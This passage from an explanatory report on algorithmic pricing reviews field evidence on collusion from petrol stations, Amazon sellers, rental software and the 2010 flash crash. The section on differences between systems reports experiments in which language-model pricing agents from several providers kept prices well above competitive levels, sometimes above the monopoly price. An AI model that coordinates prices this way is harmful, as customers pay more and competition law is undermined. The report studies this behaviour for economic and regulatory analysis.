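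A pricing manager paid on profit may also be less willing than a laboratory participant to lose money just to beat a rival. Some firms give people a smaller role. Normann and colleagues mention a large online retailer whose algorithms set prices by default, though staff can intervene.

### New competitors and existing law

Even if firms did adopt collusive programs, high prices could attract new sellers. Gardner and Londoño (2026), in *Are Algorithms Enabling Automated Collusion?*, make this argument for the Cato Institute. They write that the experiments find collusion only under specific conditions, particularly when there are few sellers and none can enter or leave the market, and that collusion weakens as researchers relax those conditions. They add that pricing software makes entry easier, because a small firm can buy forecasts that only large incumbents could once afford. They favor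 removing barriers to entry and enforcing existing antitrust law.

The experiments only partly support this argument. Random entry and exit weakened collusion in the 2020 experiment, but the index fell only to a little below 0.60. Entry also takes time, and Gardner and Londoño acknowledge that zoning rules often keep new landlords out of housing markets.

Skeptics have better reason to trust existing law when sellers share a vendor than when they use separate programs, because high prices set by separate programs are probably lawful if the sellers have no agreement. If separate programs keep prices high, customers may have to rely on new competitors, who are least likely to appear where barriers to entry are high.

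## Do prices rise when pricing software spreads?

Economists who study pricing software in real markets face problems that simulations avoid. They usually cannot see which firms use the software, firms choose when to adopt it, and prices may rise afterwards for reasons other than coordination, such as better forecasts of demand. Studies of German petrol stations, Amazon sellers and American landlords use different methods to address these problems, and their results differ.

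### German petrol stations

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report price changes within one minute to a public register, the Market Transparency Unit for Fuels. The register passes the prices to websites, phone apps and satellite navigation systems so that drivers can find the cheapest station nearby, but a competitor's pricing software can read them too. In the patience condition set out earlier, this brings $\rho$, the chance that rivals notice a price cut, close to 1.

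Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used the register's prices for about 16,000 stations from 2016 to 2018. According to trade publications, self-learning software became widely available in Germany in mid-2017, but no public record shows which stations bought it. The researchers therefore looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how fast it responded to a rival. For each measure, they found the week of the station's largest shift. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these shifts fell within four weeks of each other.

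By this rule, 3,323 stations count as adopters, and more than half of them adopted in the spring or summer of 2017. The timing supports the method, but the shifts were modest. For example, at stations where response time shifted, it fell from 64 minutes to 54 on average, a small drop for software marketed for its speed.

Adopters tended to be in denser areas with more competitors, so simply comparing them with other stations would be misleading. The researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. A head office that subsidises software makes adoption more likely at all its stations, regardless of local conditions. However, a head office that promotes new software may change its pricing policy at the same time, and the estimated effect of the software would then include the effect of the policy change.

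Adopting pricing software raised a station's average margin over the wholesale price by 0.8 cents a litre, or about 9%. Margins did not change significantly at stations with no competitor in their postcode. In postcodes with two stations, margins did not change when one adopted the software, but rose by 3.2 cents, or about 38%, when both did. If the software had only forecast demand better, stations without competitors should have gained as well.

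Later versions report different numbers but the same pattern. Clark and Ershov (2023), in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, describe a revised method that also used stations' responses to oil prices and weather. The estimated increase was about 15% on average, and almost 40% in markets of two or three stations when all of them adopted. The Marketing Science Institute's notice of a 2024 talk by Ershov (MSI, 2024) gives 30% instead of almost 40%. In the published paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) again conclude that margins in these small markets rose only if every station adopted.

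The increase also took time. In the 2021 version, margins in two-station markets changed as follows after both stations had adopted:

| Time since both adopted | Change in margin, cents per litre | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 7 to 12 months | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| More than 12 months | 3.9 | 1.8 |

Only the last increase is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and it could plausibly be from about 0.4 to 7.4 cents. The estimates come from roughly 100 markets in which both stations adopted pricing software, and the researchers could follow only a few of those markets for long.

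The learning view predicts this delay, which also counts against one version of the artefact view. Assad and colleagues point out that if the programs had simply failed to learn to compete, prices would have been high from the start and then fallen as the programs improved.

After both stations had adopted the software, the chance that one also cut its price within five minutes of the other's cut rose by 18 percentage points. There was no similar change in responses to price rises. In markets without adopters, the station that was usually more expensive was the cheaper one on about 10% of days. This undercutting more or less disappeared when both stations adopted, but the estimate is rough, since the estimated fall of 13 percentage points is larger than the initial 10%.

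Stations can also respond quickly through a fixed matching rule. In 2015, Shell promised holders of its German loyalty card that it would match the lowest price among the ten nearest stations within 30 minutes. Two studies that Assad and colleagues cite found that average petrol prices rose soon afterwards. This promise does not seem to explain the later increase, which remained when the researchers left out markets with Shell stations.

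It is also unclear whether the stations' software could have learned to collude. The Danish company a2i Systems has described a pricing program that trains a neural network on past prices, sales and traffic. The Q-learning programs tried unprofitable prices to see how rivals would respond, but a2i's description does not mention this. In theory, programs that only learn from past responses and maximise immediate profit cannot reach a collusive equilibrium. Assad and colleagues note that the description does not make clear whether a2i's program also accounts for future profits, and other vendors reveal even less.

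### Public prices without the software

The German register had been running for years before the software spread, so it cannot by itself explain why margins rose after 2017. A register may still make it easier to keep prices high, because it helps stations detect rivals' price cuts. But it also helps drivers find cheap petrol, which should lower margins. Studies of the German scheme differ on which effect was stronger.

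In Chile, where stations have 15 minutes to report a new price, the economist Fernando Luco found that the second effect was stronger. Chile introduced online disclosure region by region, so Luco could compare regions that already had it with regions that did not yet have it. Margins rose by roughly a tenth on average, and by less where drivers made more use of the price information.

This result supports one part of the data-provider view, that a shared data source can soften competition even if its operator recommends no prices and wants them to fall. The result provides little evidence about algorithms, however, because people can read a public register too.

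### Amazon sellers

*Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* studies simpler repricing tools on Amazon's marketplace, which follow rules that their makers wrote. Prices fell at first when shops adopted these tools, but later rose in markets with few competitors once some shops used resetting strategies.

Suppose one seller always charges ten cents less than its rival. The rival also undercuts by ten cents, but goes back to $25 whenever the price reaches $15. The price slides from $25 to $15, jumps back up, and the cycle repeats. In Musolff's model, the seller that resets the price chooses the top and bottom of this cycle. The first seller's minimum price doesn't matter if it is low enough, because the rival resets before the price gets there.

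The model suggests that the average price over the cycle will be the monopoly price, so customers would pay more than a monopolist would charge for part of each cycle and less for the rest. Musolff warns that cycles and prices could increase significantly if the available tools stay the same.

If a market had the initial 9.7% fall in prices and then the later 11.4% rise, the two would almost exactly cancel. In many markets, prices may only fall, because cycles were rare even though Musolff's sample covered only products with at least one seller using a repricing tool. Fisher (2025) argues that the lower prices from real pricing algorithms soon give way to higher ones. The Amazon data support this for small markets with resetting, but not as a general rule.

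Another weakness is that the study used a convenience sample, which may not represent Amazon as a whole. Shops also choose when to buy a tool, so some of the initial fall could come from shops that had already decided to compete harder.

Feedback fits these cycles best of the four accounts, because two fixed rules together produce a price path that neither seller fully controls. However, the toolmakers did choose resetting for its effect on rivals.

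A later study of Amazon found that pricing algorithms may sometimes help customers. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) models sellers whose programs set both prices and advertising bids. When searching takes customers a lot of effort, the programs can learn to bid less, and the lower advertising costs can bring prices below the competitive level. In data from Amazon, heavier use of algorithms was associated with lower prices for products that took more effort to search for, relative to products that were easier to compare.

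It is difficult to measure which sellers use an algorithm. Zhao, who co-wrote the study, inferred it from how closely sellers' prices moved together. Prices can also move together because sellers have the same supplier or face the same change in demand. The resulting index could therefore count sellers as software users when they only share a common cost, and it cannot provide independent evidence that software makes prices move together.

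### Project Nessie

In a September 2023 lawsuit, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Amazon took advantage of other shops' pricing software. According to the complaint, an Amazon algorithm called Project Nessie identified products for which other online shops were likely to follow a price increase. Amazon raised those prices and kept them high once the others had followed, which the FTC says brought in more than $1 billion. Amazon replied that Nessie was meant to stop its price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low. It said it used Nessie on some products for a few years, then dropped it because it did not work as intended.

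Nessie is one part of a wider case, which also alleges that Amazon penalises sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere. Amazon asked the judge on 16 October 2026 to dismiss part of the case, according to Action Network's campaign page *Tell the FTC and Your State Attorney General*. Rhodes (2026) reports in *Price Fixing* that both sides have filed their final pretrial answers and that a judge will hear the case without a jury in Seattle from 29 March 2027. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that the two sides have argued over that date because a separate California trial may be delayed.

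If the allegation is true, the rivals' programs only had to follow price increases predictably, as in the CMA's "predictable agent" scenario. They did not need to share a vendor with Amazon or learn to collude. Amazon's records could provide better evidence than most adoption studies, because the FTC alleges that Amazon switched Nessie off during major shopping periods and then on again. An economist with the dates could check whether rivals' prices rose when it was on and fell when it was off. Until a court has tested the evidence, the case shows only how such a strategy could work.

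### Apartment rents

Researchers know more about who used which software in the American rental market. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, collected adoption dates from archived conference surveys, press releases and social media. They matched these dates to yearly rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 in 37,216 apartment buildings across 50 metropolitan areas. By 2019, about 25% of the buildings, containing 34% of the apartments, used pricing software. The number of apartments in these buildings was close to what RealPage's disclosures implied.

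Until December 2017, two products dominated the market: RealPage's YieldStar and a competitor, Lease Rent Options (LRO), which RealPage then bought. Calder-Wang and Kim asked whether such software helped landlords respond faster to demand, or set rents as if its clients were maximising their joint profit. The two explanations predict different patterns:

| | Faster response, weak demand | Faster response, strong demand | Joint profit, at any time |
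|---|---|---|---|
| Clients' rents compared with other buildings | Lower | Higher | Higher or equal |
| Clients' occupancy compared with other buildings | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| Clients' rents as more buildings adopt | Fall | Rise | Rise |
| Clients' occupancy as more buildings adopt | Falls | Rises | Falls |

During the recession of 2008 to 2010, landlords using pricing software charged lower rents than those of similar buildings and filled more apartments. In the recovery, they charged higher rents and had more vacancies. The recession result is strong evidence that software users responded faster to market conditions, because joint pricing alone would not have pushed their rents below their competitors'.

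The researchers then compared neighbourhoods within the same metropolitan area. Where more buildings used the same software, its clients charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. A faster response cannot explain that combination. Strong local demand is also unlikely to explain it, because it should have filled more apartments. The share of buildings using the other company's software made no significant difference.

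Higher local costs could still produce the same pattern, so Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how tenants in ten cities chose between buildings. If one building raises its rent by 1%, it loses about 3.3% of its tenants. If all the buildings in the data do so, they lose only about 1.3%, because fewer tenants can find a cheaper alternative. The researchers used such estimates to calculate the mark-up each building would charge if its owner acted alone and if all clients of the same software priced together.

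Subtracting the mark-up each theory predicts from the actual rent gives two estimates of a building's costs. Unexplained changes in cost should be unrelated to, for example, the number of similar buildings nearby, which affects the mark-up but not the cost. The better theory comes closer to meeting this condition. For 2009 to 2017, that was joint pricing, both among YieldStar clients and among LRO clients. The test found no significant evidence of joint pricing between the two groups.

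The estimated cost of coordination in 2019 was about $25 per apartment per month, less than 2% of the average asking rent in the data. Across the 4.2 million apartments that used the software, that is about $1.26 billion a year, although the paper gives $1.5 billion. An article published by PYMNTS argues that the estimate is small because apartment buildings are nearly full. On this account, a building that raises its rent loses few tenants to full rivals, so an agreement with those rivals adds little to the rent it can charge.

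This cost covers only the effect of coordination and leaves out any gain in efficiency, so it differs from the software's total effect on rents. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) also isolates coordination. When Calder-Wang and Kim combined the two effects for Seattle, they found that the software lowered clients' rents in 2009, when few buildings used it and demand was weak. In 2019, when it had many more clients and demand was strong, both effects raised rents.

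The study's main limitation is that its test compares theories of pricing and cannot identify how joint pricing came about. The test also relies on a model of demand, and it assumes each building always had its 2019 management company, so it misses earlier changes of manager. The researchers argue that this error would make coordination harder to detect.

*Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a draft by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), addresses the further objection that pooled data can raise prices simply by making landlords better informed. Its method calculates the range of rents that competing landlords could have charged, whatever they knew about the market. Rents outside that range would need another explanation, such as the threat of retaliation. Until the method produces firm results, better information could still explain some of the apparent coordination.

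### Why adoption data cannot separate learning from a common vendor

The German result could be explained either by pricing algorithms learning to coordinate or by a shared vendor, since in both cases margins should rise only once competitors have adopted the software too. The delay before margins rose does not rule out a shared vendor, because a vendor might need a year to collect data or improve its recommendations.

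It would help to know whether the two stations bought the same software. Harrington (2024) treats the German stations as sharing a vendor and writes that a2i's software was widely adopted in Germany. But a2i told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active in Germany, although a trade magazine reported that its software was available there. Another vendor, Kalibrate, had contracts with two German petrol brands, but nobody outside the industry knows the vendors' market shares. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities conduct a census of petrol-pricing software.

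The rent study has this information, and its results favour the data-provider view. If separate programs had readily learned to coordinate, YieldStar and LRO clients should also have raised rents together. The study found significant evidence of coordination among clients of the same software, but not between these two groups. That does not prove the two groups never coordinated, but the contrast matters. The results also match the main pattern in Harrington's test for an agreement, because clients charged more where more of their neighbours subscribed.

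Yet a common vendor could coordinate rents without intending to. Calder-Wang and Kim point out that a program could misestimate how tenants respond to rent. Rents and demand rise together in a boom, so a careless analysis may find that higher rents barely deter tenants. A vendor might also test higher rents at many clients' buildings at once. Few tenants would leave, because the alternatives would also be more expensive, and the program would overestimate how much each building could raise its rent alone without losing tenants. Landlords would then charge something closer to a joint price because of a statistical error. This is a version of the artefact view in which the artefact could last for years.

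Copies of the same pricing program could learn to coordinate with each other even if the vendor never pooled their data, and they might do so more easily than two different programs would. An investigator could check for pooling by looking at whether the code estimates demand for one client or for all of them together.

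## Do differences between the systems prevent coordination?

Most experiments on algorithmic collusion pair a program with a copy of itself, but rival firms often buy or build different programs. Different programs might coordinate less well because one may not respond as the other would. Two experiments from 2026 tested this with language models that set prices, and their results seem to conflict. Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile when sellers differ, while *Who Leads and Who Collects* finds that mixing models has no general effect.

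### Unequal patience and unequal data

Keppo and colleagues used the two-seller market described earlier, with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of about 1.93. Their main model was a reasoning model from DeepSeek. The prompt gave each seller a discount factor, and normally showed both sellers' prices for up to 100 past periods. The researchers then changed one seller and ran each pairing ten times, for up to 1,000 periods:

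| Pair of sellers | Average price | Above competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% |
| One sees its rival's prices, the other does not | 1.58 | 7% |
| Language model and Q-learning program with a fixed strategy | 1.51 | 2% |
| Language model and Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Larger and smaller language model | 1.78 | 21% |

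Prices never settled in the two Q-learning pairings, so those rows give the lower of the two prices in the last period.

The impatient seller had a discount factor of zero, so the patience condition rules out collusion. Theory therefore correctly predicts that prices would fall, but it does not predict that they would stay 10% above the competitive level.

In the third pairing, one seller saw only its own prices, sales and profits. Data access matters in Keppo and colleagues' model because a seller cannot punish a price cut that it does not notice. The better-informed seller is therefore the one tempted to undercut, since its rival may not notice. With the two-seller figures and the experiment's discount factor of 0.95, the informed seller should still avoid undercutting if its rival notices at least one cut in 29. If the rival notices none, the informed seller gains by undercutting, however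 much it values future profits.

A typical run partly fits this explanation. The less-informed seller settled at 1.60 and stayed there. The informed seller tried 1.65, got no response, and ended up at 1.55.

The less-informed seller could still have detected a large price cut by its rival from an unexplained fall in its own sales, because demand did not vary at random. If both charged 1.93 and one cut to 1.66, the other would lose about 40% of its customers. The less-informed seller apparently did not use this information. Detection would be harder in a real market with unpredictable demand.

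Keppo and colleagues see the result as support for the RealPage settlement. However, they took data away from only one seller, while the settlement restricts what the software can use for every client. They did not test two sellers that both lacked data.

They also repeated the main pairings with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, running each five times. Prices averaged 2.31 for two patient sellers (57% above the competitive level), 2.00 with unequal patience (36%) and 2.09 with unequal data (42%). As before, the differences lowered prices, but all three averages exceed the monopoly price. If both sellers charged the average, the collusion index would be about 0.14 for the equal pair, 0.96 with unequal patience and 0.83 with unequal data. The differences therefore probably raised profits, because the equal pair's prices were so high that they drove customers away.

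### Different algorithms and more sellers

To pair a language model with a Q-learning program, Keppo and colleagues first trained two Q-learning programs against each other, then replaced one with a language model. They argue that the two kinds of algorithm cannot interpret each other's signals. In one run, the language model held its price at 1.59 to encourage stability, but the Q-learning program kept switching between prices, and the language model eventually followed it down to 1.51.

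The change of partner may explain much of the drop in collusion. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained Q-learning programs with other Q-learning programs they had not trained with, the collusion index also collapsed, and it could have taken tens of thousands of periods to recover. A run of 1,000 periods is too short to show whether a language model and a Q-learning program would eventually coordinate.

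Keppo and colleagues also added more sellers, all patient and running the same model. They report prices 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. These percentages all use the two-seller competitive price of 1.47, but the competitive price falls as sellers join. The demand formula gives the correct benchmarks:

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Reported increase | Corrected increase |
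|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 3% | 15% |

Three sellers charged the monopoly price. Five sellers never settled on a price, but even the lowest of their final prices averaged 15% above the competitive level. Adding a fourth seller weakened coordination and adding a fifth weakened it further, but by less than the reported figures suggest.

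### Models from four providers

*Who Leads and Who Collects* used the four-seller version of the market. The sellers ran the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with reasoning switched off or set to its minimum. The experiment covered 11 combinations of models, with 20 runs of 200 periods each. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of the last 50 periods.

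| Market | Collusion index | Average index of the same models on their own | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 0.79 | | 1.91 | 19 |
| Gemini only | 0.72 | | 2.29 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | | 1.51 | 14 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 1 |
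| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 5 |

GPT's index is negative because its sellers charged far more than the monopoly price of 2.05 and lost customers.

Mixed markets had an average index of 0.31 and single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect of mixing seems to depend on the models involved. Mixed markets with two Gemini sellers were more collusive than the average of the same models' single-model markets, while the other mixed markets were less collusive than the corresponding average. Gemini opens at the highest price, and both Gemini and Claude almost stop changing their prices after about 30 periods, so prices in a market with Gemini tend to stay higher.

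The evidence for an effect in any single mixture is weak. On the study's main statistical test, none of the seven effects remains significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The effect for the Gemini and GPT mixture changed direction between two batches of runs. The evidence for a reduction is strongest in the market with all four models, where the effect was nearly the same in both batches and was significant on a second test after correction.

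One unstable model could keep prices across a whole market from settling. Prices settled in only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT sellers, compared with 102 of the 120 without them. GPT's written plans contained no profit calculation, only a rule to stay near rivals' prices. Each period, GPT moved its price a little towards theirs, the rivals reacted, and the cycle repeated. This looks more like the feedback described earlier than like failed collusion.

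Gemini, the model that raised prices, earned the least of the three that colluded. In markets with Gemini and DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. Under the demand formula, that difference gives each DeepSeek seller about 25% of potential customers and each Gemini seller about 20%. Gemini rarely retaliated once prices had settled, so DeepSeek kept the advantage. Claude also earned more than Gemini when the two shared a market, and GPT earned less than any of its partners.

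Keppo and colleagues' larger and smaller models also became leader and follower, but in their experiment the leader tended to earn more. In a typical run, the larger model held a steady price early on and the smaller one learned to follow it. The larger model then cut its price to 1.75 while the smaller one stayed at about 1.80. At those prices, the larger model would earn roughly 0.34 per potential customer and the smaller one roughly 0.30. In both experiments, the seller with the slightly lower price earned more, whether or not it had led.

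### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Keppo and colleagues compare a pair of sellers with unequal patience to a pair of patient sellers, which colludes more than a pair of impatient ones. *Who Leads and Who Collects* compares a mixed market to the average of the markets in which each model competes only with copies of itself. By the second comparison, unequal patience made little difference. Two patient sellers charged 1.80 and two impatient sellers charged 1.47, an average of 1.64, while a patient seller paired with an impatient one charged 1.62.

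Keppo and colleagues mostly kept the model the same and varied its goal or data, while *Who Leads and Who Collects* varied the model and kept the instructions the same. Their results largely agree where they overlap. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one barely changed prices, and a separate experiment that paired models from different providers found no reliable reduction in collusion.

The choice of model and settings can change prices about as much as some of the differences between sellers. Four DeepSeek sellers charged 1.63 in Keppo and colleagues' experiment and 1.51 in *Who Leads and Who Collects*. Keppo and colleagues used a reasoning model with an explicit discount factor and data on up to 100 past periods. *Who Leads and Who Collects* used a different DeepSeek model with reasoning off, a general instruction to maximise long-run profit, and data on 20 past periods. Because these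 features all changed at once, the comparison cannot show which one affected prices. Neither experiment tested a mixture of language models and other algorithms in a larger market.

### Unequal repricing speed

Real firms also differ in how often they change prices. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) uses hourly prices of allergy drugs from Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens. Two retailers could change prices within the hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged 28% and 33% more. The two fast retailers also changed a product's price more often in the three days after a weekly retailer had changed it, which suggests that their software was monitoring the weekly retailers' prices.

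Suppose one shop sets its price on Sunday and its rival can respond every day. The slow shop gains little from a price cut, because the rival will respond on Monday and the slow shop can do nothing until the next Sunday. In Brown and MacKay's model, it chooses its price $p_1$ to maximise

$$(1-\alpha)\,\pi_1(p_1, p_2) + \alpha\,\pi_1(p_1, R_2(p_1))$$

where $\pi_1$ is its profit, $p_2$ the fast shop's initial price, $R_2(p_1)$ the fast shop's most profitable reply, and $\alpha$ the share of sales that come after that reply. If sales are spread evenly over the week, $\alpha$ is 6/7. At $\alpha = 0$, both shops charge the competitive price. As $\alpha$ rises, the slow shop charges more, and the fast shop raises its own price but stays below. In a letter to the CMA, MacKay and Brown describe slower firms that may "give up" on price competition in this way, without colluding.

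In Keppo and colleagues' two-seller market, if nearly all sales came after the fast seller had responded to the slow seller's price, the slow seller would charge about 1.64 and the fast one about 1.55. Without either having to punish the other, the slow seller would earn about 0.24 per potential customer and the fast one 0.30, compared with 0.22 each at the competitive price.

Those prices average 8% above the competitive level, close to the 10% that Keppo and colleagues measured for unequal patience and the 7% for unequal data. In their typical runs, too, one seller held a steady price and the other stayed about five cents below it. The sellers in those pairs may therefore have been leading and following, with little collusion left.

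Brown and MacKay estimate that algorithmic competition raised average prices across the five retailers by 5%. The estimate depends on their model of demand. They found that shipping and distribution costs did not explain most of the price differences, but slower retailers may also have customers who are less sensitive to price.

*Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, by Brown and MacKay (2025), shows that a fast firm can push prices higher still if it commits to a rule for many periods, even if its rival cares only about current profit. Suppose the fast firm matches any price immediately. If the slow firm cuts its price from 1.93 to 1.66, both end up at 1.66, and the slow firm earns 0.29 instead of 0.34. The cut immediately lowers its profit, so even a completely impatient firm has no reason to make it. Brown and MacKay report in a later abstract that when the rival used a learning rule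 in simulations, prices quickly converged to the outcome the fast firm wanted. The fast firm can earn more than its share of a cartel's profit, and customers can end up worse off than under a cartel.

Keppo and colleagues found that an impatient seller undermines collusion when both sellers move at the same speed, but that result may not hold if the impatient seller's rival is much faster. Unequal speed can also undo the benefit of restricting one firm's data. Brown and MacKay cite a study by Byrne and colleagues of a petrol retailer that, after a legal settlement, could no longer quickly monitor and respond to rivals' prices. The study found that unequal repricing speed raised prices.

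### High prices without threats

Two different algorithms can keep prices high even if one never reacts to the other. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) analyses a market in which the cheaper of two sellers makes every sale. Costs are zero and the monopoly price is 1. One seller uses a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run earns at least as much, on average, as the best single price would have earned. If both sellers use common algorithms of this kind, prices fall to the competitive level, close to zero.

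Now suppose the second seller ignores its rival and draws each price at random between 0 and 1. If the learning seller charges $p$, it makes the sale with probability $1-p$ and earns $p(1-p)$ on average, so it settles on 0.50. Customers then pay 0.375 on average.

The second seller can do better by choosing more carefully how often it charges each price. Suppose it charges at least $p$ with probability $0.37/p$, for any $p$ from 0.37 to 1. The learning seller then earns about 0.37 at every price in that range, because a lower price brings just enough extra sales to offset the smaller margin. A slight change in the probabilities makes a price just below 1 its best choice. Customers then pay about 0.74 on average, the level Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found numerically, and the sellers split the profit about equally.

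If the learning seller's algorithm meets a somewhat stricter standard, neither seller can gain much by switching to another algorithm. High prices can therefore last without retaliation and without either seller making a mistake. A test that forces the learning seller to cut its price would trigger no punishment here, because the other seller never responds.

*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, by Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), starts with $N$ sellers whose programs sustain high prices. One seller, whose profit is no higher than the median, then switches to a no-regret strategy, which represents a person setting prices by hand. After the switch, the average market price can be at most $(\ln N + 1)/N$ of the monopoly price, or 0.85 with two sellers, 0.60 with four and 0.33 with ten. A single seller with a different strategy therefore protects customers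 little in a small market but much more in a large one. This protection can disappear if the other programs recognise which seller has switched and adapt to it.

### Which differences weaken coordination

Collusion weakens most reliably when one seller ignores future profit or does not respond to a rival's price cuts, provided neither seller is much faster than the other. A program whose prices never settle also disrupts coordination, but those prices may drift above the monopoly level, so customers may not benefit. Using a different provider or a smaller model is not enough on its own to prevent collusion.

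Differences in speed and starting price tend to make some models leaders and others followers. These roles can lower prices in a market that was collusive and raise them in one that was competitive. Keppo and colleagues recommend that regulators encourage a variety of algorithms, but variety between providers would be a poor substitute for checking how the programs in a particular market respond to one another.

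The field evidence on rents gives more support to the idea that differences between systems prevent coordination. Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant sign of joint pricing between clients of the two competing products. But those products also held separate pools of client data, so the result may reflect the lack of a common vendor more than any difference between the algorithms.

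## What made trading programs crash markets together, and would AI traders do the same?

On 6 May 2010, trading programs with different owners, goals and speeds drove US share prices down together. One program was selling futures for a mutual fund company. Others belonged to high-frequency traders, firms that buy and resell many times a minute and hold very little at any moment. Arbitrage programs were buying whatever had become cheap in one market and selling its equivalent in another. All of these programs used the stream of prices and trades from the exchanges.

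### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated the crash together. Their joint report, which MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces in edited form, traces it to the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. One contract was worth about $55,000 that day. The main events, in Eastern time, were as follows:

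| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:30 | Worries about European debt have pushed the Dow Jones index down about 2.5%. Orders to buy E-minis have shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion |
| 2:32 | The mutual fund company's program starts to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3%, and shares follow |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The E-mini falls another 1.7%, to its low for the day |
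| 2:45:28 | The exchange halts E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon starts to recover |
| From about 2:45 | Buyers disappear for hundreds of individual shares and funds, some of which trade at a penny |
| 2:51 | The program finishes selling while prices are rising |
| 3:00 | Most securities are back near their earlier prices |

The mutual fund company was hedging shares it already owned. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and on 6 May it sold 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of at least this size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that also considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

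High-frequency traders were probably among the first buyers, and they built up a position of about 3,300 contracts. They do not keep such positions for long, so between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts into a falling market.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, used records of every E-mini trade to work out how much high-frequency traders and market makers could absorb. It classed 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders. Together, those accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and a larger group of slower market makers never held more than 1,500. Yet between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their positions sold over 80,000 contracts, while those increasing theirs bought only about 50,000. Arbitrageurs bought most of the remaining 30,000 and sold shares and index funds at the same time to protect themselves, which spread the fall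 to the stock market.

The high-frequency traders kept to their usual strategy during the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues found the same relationship between these traders' positions and price movements as on the previous three days. An inspector who tested their programs on an ordinary day would have learned little about how the programs would affect a market short of buyers.

### How passing contracts around sped up the selling

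In the 14 seconds before the halt, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. They were mostly trading with each other, which the official report calls a "hot-potato" effect.

This kind of trading can mislead a program that uses volume as a guide. Suppose the program sells 1,000 contracts to a fast trader, who resells 81% of them to another, who resells 81% of those, and so on. After ten further passes, the total volume is

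$$1{,}000 \times (1 + 0.81 + 0.81^2 + \dots + 0.81^{10}) \approx 4{,}700$$

The market has absorbed no more than the original 1,000 contracts, but recorded volume is 4,700. A program that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume would therefore sell about 420 contracts, compared with 90 if nobody had passed the contracts on.

Those 420 contracts then go round in the same way. Let $B$ be the number of contracts that others trade each minute for their own reasons, $s$ the number the program sells, and $m$ the number of times each of those changes hands. In the next minute the program sells

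$$s_{\text{new}} = 0.09\,(B + m\,s)$$

If $B$ is 10,000 and nobody passes contracts on ($m = 1$), the program's sales settle at about 990 a minute. With $m = 4.7$, they settle at about 1,560, nearly 60% more. Sales would grow without limit only if each contract changed hands more than 11 times. Faster selling is not enough to cause a crash, which also requires a shortage of buyers.

According to the official report, the program sold faster as volume rose. But the burst of high-frequency traders passing contracts to one another just before the halt came too late to explain most of the fall. Their earlier trading mattered more, since they accounted for a third of all volume between 2:41 and 2:44.

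### Safety pauses that removed the buyers

The E-mini was already recovering when individual shares had their own crisis, losing most of their usual buyers. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening. Each pause was a sensible precaution, but the sudden fall triggered many of them together.

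Staff then had to decide whether to start trading again. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010) describes interviews that SEC teams held with these firms. Many could not tell whether prices were really moving that fast or their data were wrong. They could not trade on wrong data, and they did not necessarily want to trade even if the prices were real. Firms also feared that exchanges would later cancel some trades and leave them with only half of a hedged position.

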